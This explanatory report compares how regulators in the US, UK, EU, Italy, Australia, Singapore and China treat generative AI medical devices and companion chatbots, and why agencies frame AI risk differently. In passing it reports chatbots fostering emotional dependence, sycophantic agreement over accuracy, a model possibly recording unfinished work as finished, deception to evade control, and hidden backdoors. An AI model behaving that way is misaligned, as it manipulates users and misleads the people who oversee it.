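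By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI, but none that used generative AI. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper the agency published in August, sets out possible approaches to such devices. It makes no policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. One idea is to assess these products somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, with examinations first and supervision afterwards. The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for closer monitoring later. That might suit a model that nobody can test exhaustively, but patients would bear more of the risk while evidence accumulated.

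The FDA would still evaluate the finished device, not the model inside it. A model's developer could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file about the model, which device makers could then cite with the developer's permission. A lawyer quoted in MedTech Dive compares this to a gel capsule maker showing the FDA its ingredients without revealing them to the drug companies that buy the capsules. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove its own product safe.

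The statute does not obviously require such light regulation, since it defines a device to include "any component, part, or accessory". The FDA could try to treat a model inside a diagnostic tool as a component, although a court might disagree. But by long-standing policy, the FDA applies its manufacturing rules mostly to the makers of finished devices and leaves them to check their suppliers. A device maker can inspect screws and batteries, but it often can't inspect a rented model any better than a bank can.

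### Britain, the European Union and Singapore

In Britain, too, whether software counts as a medical device depends on the purpose its maker intends. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) wrote in 2023 that a general-purpose language model was unlikely to be a medical device if its developer made no medical claims, but that one adapted for medical purposes probably would be. The MHRA has been reforming its software rules since 2021, and plans to move more software into higher risk classes, where makers can no longer certify their own products. Since 2024 it has also run a scheme called AI Airlock, in which companies test difficult products with regulators. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare. Most of these reforms concern what a company must do once its product counts as a device, so they would not by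 themselves make a chatbot subject to device rules if its developer makes no medical claim.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has the same trigger but is stricter about software for doctors because it has no equivalent of the American exclusion for decision support. In 2017 the EU's highest court held, under the previous law, that software is a device if it uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses. Software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment must now usually be checked by an independent certification body. A company could therefore sell a drug-interaction checker to American doctors without FDA review but need a certificate to sell it in France.

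The AI Act classifies AI devices that need such a check as high-risk and adds requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements have not yet taken effect. The European Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the package that amended the act in 2026, postponed them for products such as medical devices until August 2028 at the latest. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed removing most of the act's direct requirements for medical devices and relying on device law instead.

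The AI Act matters more for developers of general-purpose models. It requires them to give documentation to companies that build on their models, whereas the FDA has only suggested a voluntary file. Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, whether or not they make a medical claim. Schwab and colleagues explain that the amendments also let a defined class of companies report incidents involving their AI systems directly to the AI Office instead of through national authorities. For medical devices, injuries are still reported under device law, and the AI Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights.

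Singapore took a different approach in 2026, when its health ministry and Health Sciences Authority issued guidance on AI in healthcare. Schwab and colleagues found three provisions in it that call for evaluating the general-purpose model itself, which sector-specific rules very rarely do. A hospital in Singapore could use them to question a supplier about the model as well as the finished tool. But the provisions are unenforceable, so a developer could refuse to answer without breaking any rule in the guidance.

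### One model, three products

Suppose a general-purpose model sometimes mistakes the early signs of a heart attack for stress. A woman describes an ache in her jaw and unusual tiredness, the model suggests rest, and she dies the next day. The model would give the same answer in any of three products, but American device law treats those products differently.

| Product | Safety evidence before sale | Who must report the death to the FDA? | Does the FDA regulate the model's developer? |
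|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant, sold by the developer without medical claims | None | Nobody | No |
| Wellness app, sold by another firm for managing stress | None, while it stays within the wellness policy | Nobody, in practice | No |
| Diagnostic aid, sold by another firm to tell patients whether they may be having a heart attack | Evidence that the finished product is safe and effective for this use | The firm that sells the aid | No, though it may submit a voluntary file |

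The maker of the diagnostic aid normally has 30 days to report a death that the product may have caused or contributed to. The maker would also have to investigate, and the FDA could seek a recall. If the maker traced the fault to the underlying model, the FDA still could not simply order the model's developer to correct the other two products. If the developer itself sold the diagnostic aid, it would be a device maker, but only for that product.

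If the third firm sold its aid to doctors instead of patients, the aid would still need FDA review, because a possible heart attack leaves no time to examine the software's reasoning. A tool that helped doctors choose a treatment for long-term back pain could avoid review, even if it ran on the same model.

In the EU, the maker of the diagnostic aid would likewise need evidence and have to report the death. The main difference from American law is that, if the model posed systemic risk under the AI Act, its developer could have to report the death to the AI Office even if the woman had used one of the first two products. The developer would first have to find out about the death and accept that the model had contributed to it. British device law would distinguish between the three products much as American law does. Singapore's guidance could prompt a buyer to ask about the model's weakness,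 but it would not force anyone to report the death.

### Should a maker's claims decide?

Defining devices by their intended use keeps device law within manageable limits. A law that covered every product someone might foreseeably use for medical advice would cover search engines, textbooks and online forums. A company can decide what it claims about a product even though it cannot control what users ask. Under this rule, a small firm can also learn fairly early whether it needs an expensive clinical study. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses including model developers, accepts in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that riskier devices need more scrutiny, but it urges the FDA not to apply the word "device" to tools outside the statutory definition.

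The drawback is that companies can often choose whether to be regulated. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by concentrating on uses such as administration. This is legal, and sometimes it keeps AI away from decisions it would make badly. But it also discourages a company from testing its chatbot on heart attack symptoms and advertising the result, since the advertisement could make the chatbot a medical device. A competitor that made no such claim would avoid the burden of regulation even if its chatbot gave worse answers.

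Medical use of chatbots is also hard to call unforeseeable, since OpenAI counts the people who ask about their health. In 2025 the company published HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions, built with 262 doctors. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic illnesses, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. EU device law requires makers to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, but only once their product counts as a device.

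Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for how generative AI devices perform, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. These groups have an interest in avoiding blame, but their argument has merit because a doctor sees only a few of a model's answers. Since it applies only to devices, though, it does not help someone who uses a general chatbot at home.

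It is easier to defend using intended use to decide which products need approval before sale than to decide which companies must report harm. No trial could cover every medical question a chatbot might receive, and banning chatbots until one did would take useful advice away from people who have no doctor. Reporting serious injuries would be much less of a burden, and a company that knows millions of people ask its product about their health could reasonably set up a way to receive such reports. Many reports would be hard to interpret, because a sick person may die after talking to a chatbot for unrelated reasons. The FDA already faces that problem with devices, and asks makers to report when a product may have contributed to a death, without waiting for proof.

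## What happens when several agencies examine the same companion chatbot?

Companion chatbots are programs that people talk to as a friend, partner or confidant. Since 2023, agencies responsible for personal data, consumer protection, medical devices and online safety have all examined them. These cases are about as close as regulation comes to an experiment in which the agency changes while the technology stays much the same.

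A hypothetical user makes the agencies easier to compare. He is a 58-year-old widower who has talked to a companion chatbot for four hours every evening for the past year. He knows it is software and pays for a version that acts as his partner. He has stopped seeing his friends and panics when the service is down. His problem is emotional dependence, which here means relying on the chatbot so heavily for comfort that it crowds out the rest of his life and he finds it hard to stop. Nobody has stolen his data, shown him anything illegal or misled him about the price.

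### Replika in Italy

Replika is a companion chatbot from the American company Luka. Users create a character and choose whether it will be a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and Luka blocked Italian users. Allen & Overy's *Garante restricts personal data processing by an AI chatbot* explains that the order followed press reports of a risk to minors and "emotionally vulnerable individuals".

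The Garante still needed grounds in the GDPR. Its final decision on the case, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), states that the 2023 order cited the articles on general principles, legal basis, children's consent, sensitive data and data protection by design. Luka said it handled users' data to fulfil its contract with them. The Garante objected that a contract could not justify handling children's data, and that Luka had no way to tell which users were children.

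In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the block on six conditions. Luka had to show people a proper privacy notice before they registered, ask their age, stop rejected children from entering another birth date, and make it easy for users to see, correct or delete their data. It also had to submit plans for keeping out under-18s and for letting users flag inappropriate answers. Only the flagging plan concerned how the chatbot talks to adults, and it would help the widower only if he flagged answers in conversations he enjoys.

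Luka also promised to end sexual conversations in Italy and to offer a free version alongside a paid one with romantic content. It argued that the payment card would serve as an extra age check, which makes some sense as a way to keep children out. But the paid romantic content is also the feature most likely to deepen the widower's attachment, and Luka was presenting it as a safeguard.

In February 2023 Luka cut off sexual conversations for users everywhere, and many adults grieved publicly, as if a partner had changed overnight. The company soon restored the feature for people who had joined before that month. In its correspondence with the Garante, Luka described the cutoff as a content moderation measure.

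Luka also told the Garante that it improved its model using people's reactions to messages, with labels such as "love" and "meaningless", their satisfaction ratings, and short pieces of conversation from which it said it had removed identifying details. A privacy regulator will want to know whether those details are gone. Someone worried about dependence would ask whether a model tuned on what people love becomes harder to leave. The Garante could have tried to raise that question too, because the GDPR requires personal data to be used fairly.

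The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. According to the Garante's *AI*, a press release issued that May, Luka had not identified a legal basis for its processing by the date of the block, its privacy notice was inadequate, and it had no age checks although it claimed to exclude minors. Its newer age checks were still deficient. The EDPB's *AI*, a notice about the same case, lists six GDPR articles behind the decision, which no longer include those on children's consent and sensitive data. The press release does not mention emotionally vulnerable adults. Luka's appeal was pending when the release came out.

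The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka developed the model, including the company's risk assessments and the kinds of data it used. This extends the authority's scrutiny to the underlying model, though its concern is again personal data.

### Two American agencies in one autumn

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer protection law, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their chatbots. It did not include Luka. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, and its announcement was mainly about children and teenagers.

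The questions covered much more than the announcement. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) defines an AI companion to include any generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication, for instance by offering emotional support, advice or entertainment. It defines a "negative impact" as any actual or potential adverse effect, including one from "extended or excessive use". The companies had to report the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile of the minutes people spent with each product per day, with separate figures for users aged 25 and over. They also had to explain how they made money from engagement, which features they had designed to lengthen conversations, and what research they had on the effects.

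Someone like the widower would probably rank near the top of those usage figures. The FTC's request also covered any company research showing that its heaviest users were unhappy, or that a feature made it harder for them to stop. No other Western agency discussed here asked questions so well suited to finding adult dependence.

The FTC's plans for the answers are less clear. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that he expected to publish the study in 2027 and did not want "to learn about the market through enforcement". He planned to rely on the agency's existing powers over deception, unfairness and false advertising. The companies' answers would show what consumers expect, which would help the FTC judge whether the companies' claims are false.

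The widower's case is a poor fit for deception, because nobody has deceived him. *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots* (Scott and Gillibrand, 2026), written by two American senators, brought a case that does fit to the agency's attention. A flirtatious Meta chatbot invited a retiree to New York, and he died after a fall on his way to meet someone he believed was a real woman.

An unfairness claim is more promising. Under American law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. A company would reply that the widower can avoid the injury by closing the app. The FTC could answer that the company designed the app to be difficult to close, and the documents the agency has demanded might prove that. So the FTC has a legal basis for acting on emotional dependence, although Ferguson seems in no hurry to use it.

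Eight weeks after the FTC sent its orders, the FDA's advisers on digital health met to discuss generative AI for mental health. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the chair, Ami Bhatt, began by excluding "broadly available generative AI tools". The meeting covered devices intended to diagnose, treat or prevent mental health conditions, a definition also used in the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). No products in this category had been approved. The widower's chatbot was outside the meeting's scope because its maker sells companionship and romance and does not claim to treat grief.

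Speakers at the meeting repeatedly discussed products that people were already using. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described a grey area in which companies market a product for another purpose but people use it for their mental health. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient asked the FDA to regulate companions as devices. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, argued that the distinction between wellness and treatment doesn't work because a user with a mild problem may quickly reach a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot for people with stress or relationship problems, argued that such products were low-risk and that the FDA's existing rules were enough. *Paranoid Android*, a bulletin on the meeting from the law firm AGG, identifies the key question as whether mental health chatbots should be medical devices.

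Emotional dependence was a minor topic in the FDA committee's discussion. ICT&health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025) reports that committee members warned against underestimating the effects of long-term engagement with AI. But medical researchers also have reason to want engagement. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the committee that digital treatments often fail because people don't engage with them. In a randomised trial, his team's chatbot Therabot produced strong improvements in symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Someone testing a treatment is likely to see a patient's return every evening as a success, unless somebody asks what the patient has given up to do so.

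The committee could only advise, and it ordered nothing.

### Pornography checks and a paper on intimacy

A one-to-one chatbot like the widower's can fall outside the UK's Online Safety Act. *AI chatbots and online regulation*, published by Ofcom, explains that any change to Ofcom's powers is up to government and Parliament.

Pornography gave Ofcom grounds to open an investigation in January 2026 into Novi, a company that offers companion characters. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) puts Novi's audience at nearly 6.5 million people a month worldwide, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in the United Kingdom. The case is about whether Novi checked ages well enough to keep children away from pornographic material. If Ofcom wins, adult users will have to prove their age but can then use the service as before.

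Ofcom has been much more curious about AI companions in its research. On 24 November 2026 it published *Artificial Intimacy*, a discussion paper on how people in the UK engage with AI companions and what this could mean for online safety. Ofcom's news release from the same day, *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, reports that both children and adults turn to chatbots for companionship. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 81 per cent of people aged 11 to 17 in the survey had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64 per cent of adults. Among users aged 8 to 17, 9 per cent had used one for company or as someone to talk to.

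That 9 per cent measures companionship, which is much weaker than dependence. It would include both a teenager who once told a chatbot about a bad day and one who talks to it all night.

In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent legal notices to four companion services asking how they protected children from sexual conversations and encouragement of self-harm. Since March 2026, enforceable industry codes have also required companion chatbots to keep such material from children, even when no other user is involved in the conversation. eSafety therefore does not have Ofcom's problem with one-to-one chatbots, but its rules would help the widower no more than Ofcom's would.

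### China writes a rule about dependence

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, instead wrote rules specifically for human-like AI. Its December 2025 draft covered AI that imitates a human personality and interacts with people emotionally. The draft would have required providers to assess how dependent their users were and to intervene if someone showed extreme emotions or signs of addiction. It would also have barred them from designing AI to replace users' social lives or induce dependence.

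The final rules, which the regulator and several ministries issued in April 2026, took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that offer sustained emotional interaction, which leaves out ordinary customer service bots and work assistants. Providers may not pander to users or induce emotional dependence in ways that damage users' real relationships. They must remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and they may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors.

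The widower would therefore see two reminders in a typical evening, and could complain that the company had encouraged him to drop his friends. Under these rules, his dependence counts as a harm even if no one finds a false claim, a child user or a misused record.

To notice that a user is becoming dependent, a company has to monitor what he tells his chatbot, which is some of the most private information he has. A European data protection authority would want a legal basis for that. The privacy risk is greater in China, where the state has wide access to companies' data and the same regulator polices political speech online. The regulator's rules for human-like AI also ban content that endangers national security. The rules don't make clear how a company should distinguish dependence from a hobby, and they are too recent for anyone to know whether reminders to take a break change users'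 habits.

### The agencies compared

The table lists what each agency had done by early December 2026, or could do under its current rules.

| Agency | Legal trigger | Harm as the agency describes it | Remedy | What its account leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garante, Italy | Use of personal data | Risk to minors and vulnerable people, no legal basis, poor privacy notice, no age check | Block, €5 million fine, order to comply | Whether an adult can stop using the product |
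| FTC, United States | For a study, a decision by its commissioners; for a lawsuit, an unfair or deceptive practice | "Negative impact", including from "extended or excessive use" | Compulsory answers so far; it could sue | Any finding yet on how much use is harmful |
| FDA, United States | A maker's intention to diagnose, treat or prevent a condition | Missed crises, misread symptoms, poor therapy | Review before sale; the meeting only produced advice | Companions sold for friendship or romance |
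| Ofcom, United Kingdom | In the Novi case, pornographic material | Children's access to pornography | Fines and orders to comply | The relationship between an adult and the chatbot |
| eSafety, Australia | Material unsuitable for children | Sexual conversations and encouragement of self-harm | Compulsory answers, fines | Adults |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Sustained emotional interaction with human-like AI | Emotional dependence, addiction, damage to real relationships | Design duties, reminders, penalties | A clear line between dependence and heavy use |

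Only the Chinese rules mention dependence like the widower's and require companies to address it. The FTC comes close by asking about excessive use, but its chairman's plans for enforcement would mostly reduce the problem to false claims. In Italy, concern for vulnerable people helped start the case, but the remedies dealt with privacy notices and age checks. The FDA's definition excluded the widower's product before the discussion began. Ofcom's research may well describe people like him, but its case against Novi concerns only children, as do eSafety's codes.

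### How much does the comparison prove?

The best evidence that mandates matter comes from the two American agencies, the FTC and the FDA, which looked at chatbots within eight weeks of each other under the same president. The FTC's definition of a companion included programs that offer emotional support, whatever the maker claimed to be selling. The FDA's advisers left out most such programs because their makers did not claim to treat an illness. This difference closely follows the agencies' statutes.

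Even this comparison is imperfect, because the FTC was demanding documents from companies while the FDA was asking experts for advice on future products. The FDA could not easily regulate the widower's chatbot under its statute, but that only partly explains why it kept the subject off the agenda. It could still have asked its advisers to discuss whether companions should count as devices, since a public meeting requires much less legal authority than an enforcement case.

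The contrast between Italy in 2023 and China in 2026 is the most striking, but it is also the weakest evidence of how mandates affect regulation. Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, applied a general privacy law to a single American app soon after ChatGPT had made chatbots famous. China wrote new rules for a whole class of products three years later, under a different political system, when far more people had AI companions. The Garante could not have issued China's rules, but the two cases differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the contrast comes from the regulators' mandates.

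In the same year, Ofcom studied companionship among children and adults and investigated a companion service over pornography. Its staff evidently knew that people formed attachments to chatbots, but the act limited what they could do about it. The FTC's questions were likewise broader than its announcement, though the FTC itself chose what to emphasize.

### Do the partial views add up?

Together, the agencies' actions give children considerable protection. The Garante's conditions, Ofcom's investigation and the Australian codes all push companies towards checking ages. In the United States, at least seven states have restricted how chatbots interact with minors, according to MLex. Gaps remain, since the Garante found Luka's age checks deficient two years after the block, but several agencies can act when a company fails to protect a child.

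Adults get much less protection. In Italy, the widower would have a clearer privacy notice and an easier way to delete his data. In the United Kingdom, he might have to prove his age. Since November 2025, a New York state law has required companion services to remind all users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human, but he already knows that. Each measure works against the harm it was written for, but even together they do not protect against dependence.

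Agencies can pool their powers and still miss a harm. When the parent company of Character.AI, a large companion service, went bankrupt in October 2026, forty state attorneys general asked for protections in any sale of the business. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the company held private conversations about users' mental health and relationships, and that a buyer could reverse its voluntary restrictions on minors. Both concerns were well founded, but the announcement does not discuss what a new owner might do to adults who had grown attached to a character, such as raising the price of keeping it.

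Private lawsuits can fill part of the gap, because a court can consider an injury that falls outside every agency's mandate. MLex counted at least 20 wrongful death cases against AI companies by June 2026, and vulnerable adults as well as parents were suing. But a lawsuit usually requires a serious injury, and the widower has only lost touch with his friends.

It is also debatable whether anyone should protect him. Adults may spend their evenings as they like, and people neglect their friends for television, work and religion without a regulator stepping in. The chatbot may be doing him some good. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the FDA committee about early studies in which people's symptoms improved after they used AI chatbots, though he warned that models tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. A rule that made companions colder or cut people off from them could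 hurt the loneliest users most. Changes to Replika's companions hurt users in 2023.

That is a good reason not to ban companions for adults, but it is a weak argument against finding out how many people are in the widower's position and whether companies design for it. The FTC has already asked the companies for most of the information it would need to answer both questions.

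## Is the mandate the cause, or are politics, expertise and rivalry?

The FDA could have asked its advisers about companion chatbots but did not. The FTC asked companies about excessive use, then talked mostly about children. The law allowed both agencies to do more, so something else must have influenced these choices. Scholars of government have long debated why agencies make such choices, mostly without AI in mind, and four of their explanations are useful here.

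### Why an agency might describe a new risk in old terms

One explanation is legal. In *Old Statutes, New Problems*, Freeman and Spence (2014) describe a Congress too divided to update its laws, which leaves agencies to handle new problems under statutes that fit them badly. One of their cases is the Environmental Protection Agency, which had to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act, a law written with smog and soot in mind. The act requires permits for sources that emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. Those thresholds work for sulphur dioxide, but large apartment blocks can emit that much carbon dioxide, so the agency set a far higher threshold for greenhouse gases. Wallach (2013), in *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks?*, calls this kind of problem statutory mismatch.

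If the law is the main cause, an agency's description of AI risk should change when its statute changes and stay the same when only its leaders change. Its staff should also know about more risks than they publish. But the law can't explain everything. On Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, a review of Freeman and Spence's article begins with the Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899, which banned dumping refuse that might obstruct ships. The government used the act for that purpose for about two-thirds of a century. Then the environmental movement grew, and federal lawyers used the same wording against factories that polluted rivers.

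The political scientist James Q. Wilson paid more attention to the people inside agencies. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), he described how staff come to share a sense of mission, or a common view of their agency's central task. Agency heads protect their autonomy, above all by keeping rivals away from that task, and often refuse work outside the mission even if it would bring money and power. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, long kept the FBI out of drug cases because he feared they would corrupt his agents. If Wilson is right, we would expect agencies to sometimes turn down AI work that their statutes plainly allow, and to fight hardest for work that another agency also wants.

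Officials split by party in the dispute between the FCC and the Federal Election Commission over AI in political advertisements, although it looks like a fight between rival agencies. If they had been defending their agency's territory, the officials at each agency would have united across party lines.

Daniel Carpenter explains what agencies do by their reputations. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of drug regulation at the FDA, he argued that an agency's power depends on what audiences such as politicians, doctors, companies and the press believe about it. The FDA became famous after one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, held up the approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries. Carpenter also found that FDA officials were already demanding evidence that drugs worked before Congress explicitly required it in 1962. On this account, two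 agencies with the same powers but different audiences should choose different risks to address, and an agency with a strong reputation may go beyond its statute.

Memory of a political defeat can have the opposite effect. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes how the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary food to children in 1978. The Washington Post mocked the agency as a "national nanny", and Congress cut back its powers. An official who remembers that might hesitate to limit how long a company's chatbot can talk with a lonely adult, even if the statute allows it.

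Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell (2006), in *A theory of risk colonisation*, distinguish risks to society from risks to the institution managing them, such as blame or a lawsuit. No regulator can prevent every harm, so each possible failure also threatens the regulator. They use "risk colonisation" to mean that managing risk comes to define what an agency regulates, how it does so and why. If they are right, an agency can be expected to respond more to blame than to harm. It would demand more paperwork after a scandal even if nobody had learned anything new about the danger, and it would neglect serious harms for which nobody would blame it. An agency that mainly feared blame would also avoid risky new tasks that an agency trying to build a reputation might take on.

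Most cases fit several of these explanations at once. When the Bank of England answered its critics in Parliament by pointing to its tests of AI risks, it may have been protecting its reputation or preparing a defence against future blame, but it also has a legal duty to protect financial stability. Cases in which one factor changed while others stayed the same are more informative.

### The FTC under new leaders

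Section 5 of the FTC Act has banned unfair or deceptive practices since 1938, and Congress has not rewritten it for AI. In April 2021 FTC staff wrote that it covered the sale or use of racially biased algorithms. They told companies to test algorithms for discrimination before using them and periodically afterwards. In December 2023 the agency banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid's system had wrongly flagged customers as suspected shoplifters, more often in stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. The FTC accused the company of several failings, including not considering that some customers faced a higher risk of error because of their race or gender.

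Andrew Ferguson became chairman of the FTC in January 2025. The case of Rytr, which sells AI writing software, is the clearest sign of what changed. In 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving its customers the means to deceive people, because its tool could produce unlimited product reviews full of invented details. That December, the agency approved a settlement that banned Rytr for 20 years from selling a review generator. Ferguson and another Republican commissioner dissented.

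A year later, under the same statute, the FTC's new leadership set the settlement aside. The *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* relies on no new facts about Rytr. Ferguson and his one remaining colleague concluded that the original complaint described no violation, because the tool had honest uses and the complaint did not show that anyone had published a fake review made with it.

The White House had told the FTC to look for old orders that unduly burdened AI innovation, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the Rytr decision as the first result. But Ferguson had made much the same legal argument in his first dissent in September 2024, before the presidential election, so the decision was not simply obedience, and he may sincerely have thought the law required it. Leadership mattered because commissioners could read the statute either way. The new leadership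 also removed at least three posts about AI written by the staff of the previous chair, Lina Khan, according to a Wired report cited in Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*.

### When correcting a model could count as deception

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to issue a statement on state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. On 1 July 2026 the agency published a proposed statement, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

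The FTC argues that AI companies tell customers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim for the best possible answer, and that customers rely on this. A company that secretly trains its model to pursue some other goal may therefore be deceiving customers, if the difference matters to their decisions. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) describes the FTC's example of a company that trains a model to correct what its developers consider "historical injustices" in the facts. A company can avoid the problem by disclosing its goal, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) says it is unclear whether telling users that outputs are designed to comply with anti-discrimination law would be enough.

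The FTC's main target is the revised version of Colorado's AI Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The agency fears that developers will distort accurate outputs to avoid liability for unequal results. It believes that this would be deceptive, that complying with a state law would not excuse it, and that federal law would override any state law that required it.

Suppose a model that ranks job applicants gives older people lower scores, and its developer quietly adjusts the scores. In 2021, FTC staff told companies to look for discrimination and prevent it. Under the 2026 proposal, the adjustment itself could be a violation. The two positions conflict when a model's predictions are accurate but have unequal results, or when people disagree about what accuracy means. They don't conflict in a case like Rite Aid's. Its system was wrong about the people it flagged, so correcting its racial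 errors would have made it more accurate.

The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 colleagues asked the FTC not to adopt the statement. They agreed that companies should answer for what they say about their models. But they argued that no model is neutral to begin with, because developers shape its answers by choosing its training data and training it further. They also pointed out that developers deliberately change outputs to keep models from helping people make weapons of mass destruction.

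This last point matters for frontier models because a model that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen is not pursuing its user's objective. Developers who openly publish their rules on such refusals would probably be safe, but PPC Land notes that the FTC has not defined the boundary between safety training and ideological steering.

The proposal extends consumer law quite far into the model layer in one respect. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) expects the FTC to focus on whether developers are open about the objectives their systems are designed to pursue, which someone worried about misaligned AI would also want to know. But the proposal concerns goals that a company chose and hid, and it excludes false answers that result from technical limits. It would probably not cover a model that had accidentally learned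 to record unfinished work as finished, unless the developer had made false claims about the model's reliability. The attorneys general objected to the exclusion because, as developers learn to prevent false answers, allowing them may become a design choice.

The proposal is not in force. Comments closed on 31 July, the Federal Register still listed it as proposed at the end of August, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* calls a policy statement the least binding of the FTC's tools. The argument about state law is also untested in court. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that generally favours free markets, told the FTC it knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to obey both state and federal law. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, and two allied organisations argued that the proposal exceeds the FTC's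 authority and violates freedom of speech by having the agency judge which outputs are accurate enough.

The FTC's history is hard to explain by law alone, because the agency went from warning companies about biased algorithms to warning them about secretly correcting bias, while the wording of its statute stayed the same. The FCC similarly turned from cloned voices to state AI laws under a new chairman. But the FTC's statute still had some effect, because in both periods officials had to describe AI as a source of unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. The agency's leaders decided which conduct to describe that way.

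### Two institutes with new names

The British and American AI safety institutes both began in late 2023 as teams of specialists who would test advanced models, and neither had a statute that defined which risks it should study. Each government could therefore change its institute's mission with an announcement.

The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. On 3 June the US Commerce Department turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The table shows how the announcements and the institutes' work around that time changed the list of risks.

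| Institute | Dropped or played down | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Bias and freedom of speech | Help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | A team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse, run with the Home Office |
| United States | Fairness, and "safety" as a general aim | Cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons | Foreign AI systems, hidden backdoors, foreign influence, competition with other countries |

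A loss of expertise can't explain the British change, because researchers who had tested models for bias still knew how to do it after the institute was renamed. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the public that the institute's work would not change, and on the most serious risks that was largely true. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million research project on preventing misalignment. Its report on AI trends that December even covered people's emotional reliance on chatbots, which has little to do with security.

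The timing suggests ministers were thinking about their audience. Three days before the renaming, US Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in a speech at an AI summit in Paris. A British institute that wanted to keep working with American companies and officials had good reason to talk about security, as Carpenter's account would predict. Ministers may also have thought "security" described the institute's work better, and its chair said security had been the focus from the start.

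The American change went further. In March 2025 Wired reported that the institute's parent agency had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with outside researchers and asked them to help reduce "ideological bias". The June announcement also gave the centre the job of resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In September the centre published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated the Chinese government's narratives and how easily attackers could hijack the models.

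The US government treated loss of control less consistently. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which led to the American institute, listed evading human control through deception as a danger of powerful models. The June announcement did not mention this danger and promised a focus on "demonstrable" risks. But a month later, the White House's AI Action Plan gave the centre a role in a research programme on controlling AI systems. An agency's public list of risks can therefore omit some that it works on.

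The British case is the better test because the government, the minister and most of the staff stayed the same. In the United States, a new president had taken office and the institute's first director left in February 2025, so the mission changed along with the politics and some of the people. The British case shows that a government can change which AI risks a team of experts officially studies without replacing the experts. It also gives some support to Wilson, because staff with a strong sense of mission seem to have carried on with much of their earlier work. However, it does not isolate the effect of law, since no statute changed.

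### Bending the risk or dividing the work?

Critics who accuse agencies of distorting AI risk to fit their mandates assume that a neutral definition of AI risk exists. A defender of sector regulators would reply that each agency is doing its part. Australia's banking regulator, for example, saw the danger of banks suddenly losing access to a model. A single AI agency would have to learn about bond markets, sepsis alarms and phone masts, and might learn more slowly than the existing agencies can learn about AI. Specialists also do their own jobs worse if they try to cover everything, because a bank inspector who tests whether a model can explain how to grow anthrax has less time to check for money laundering.

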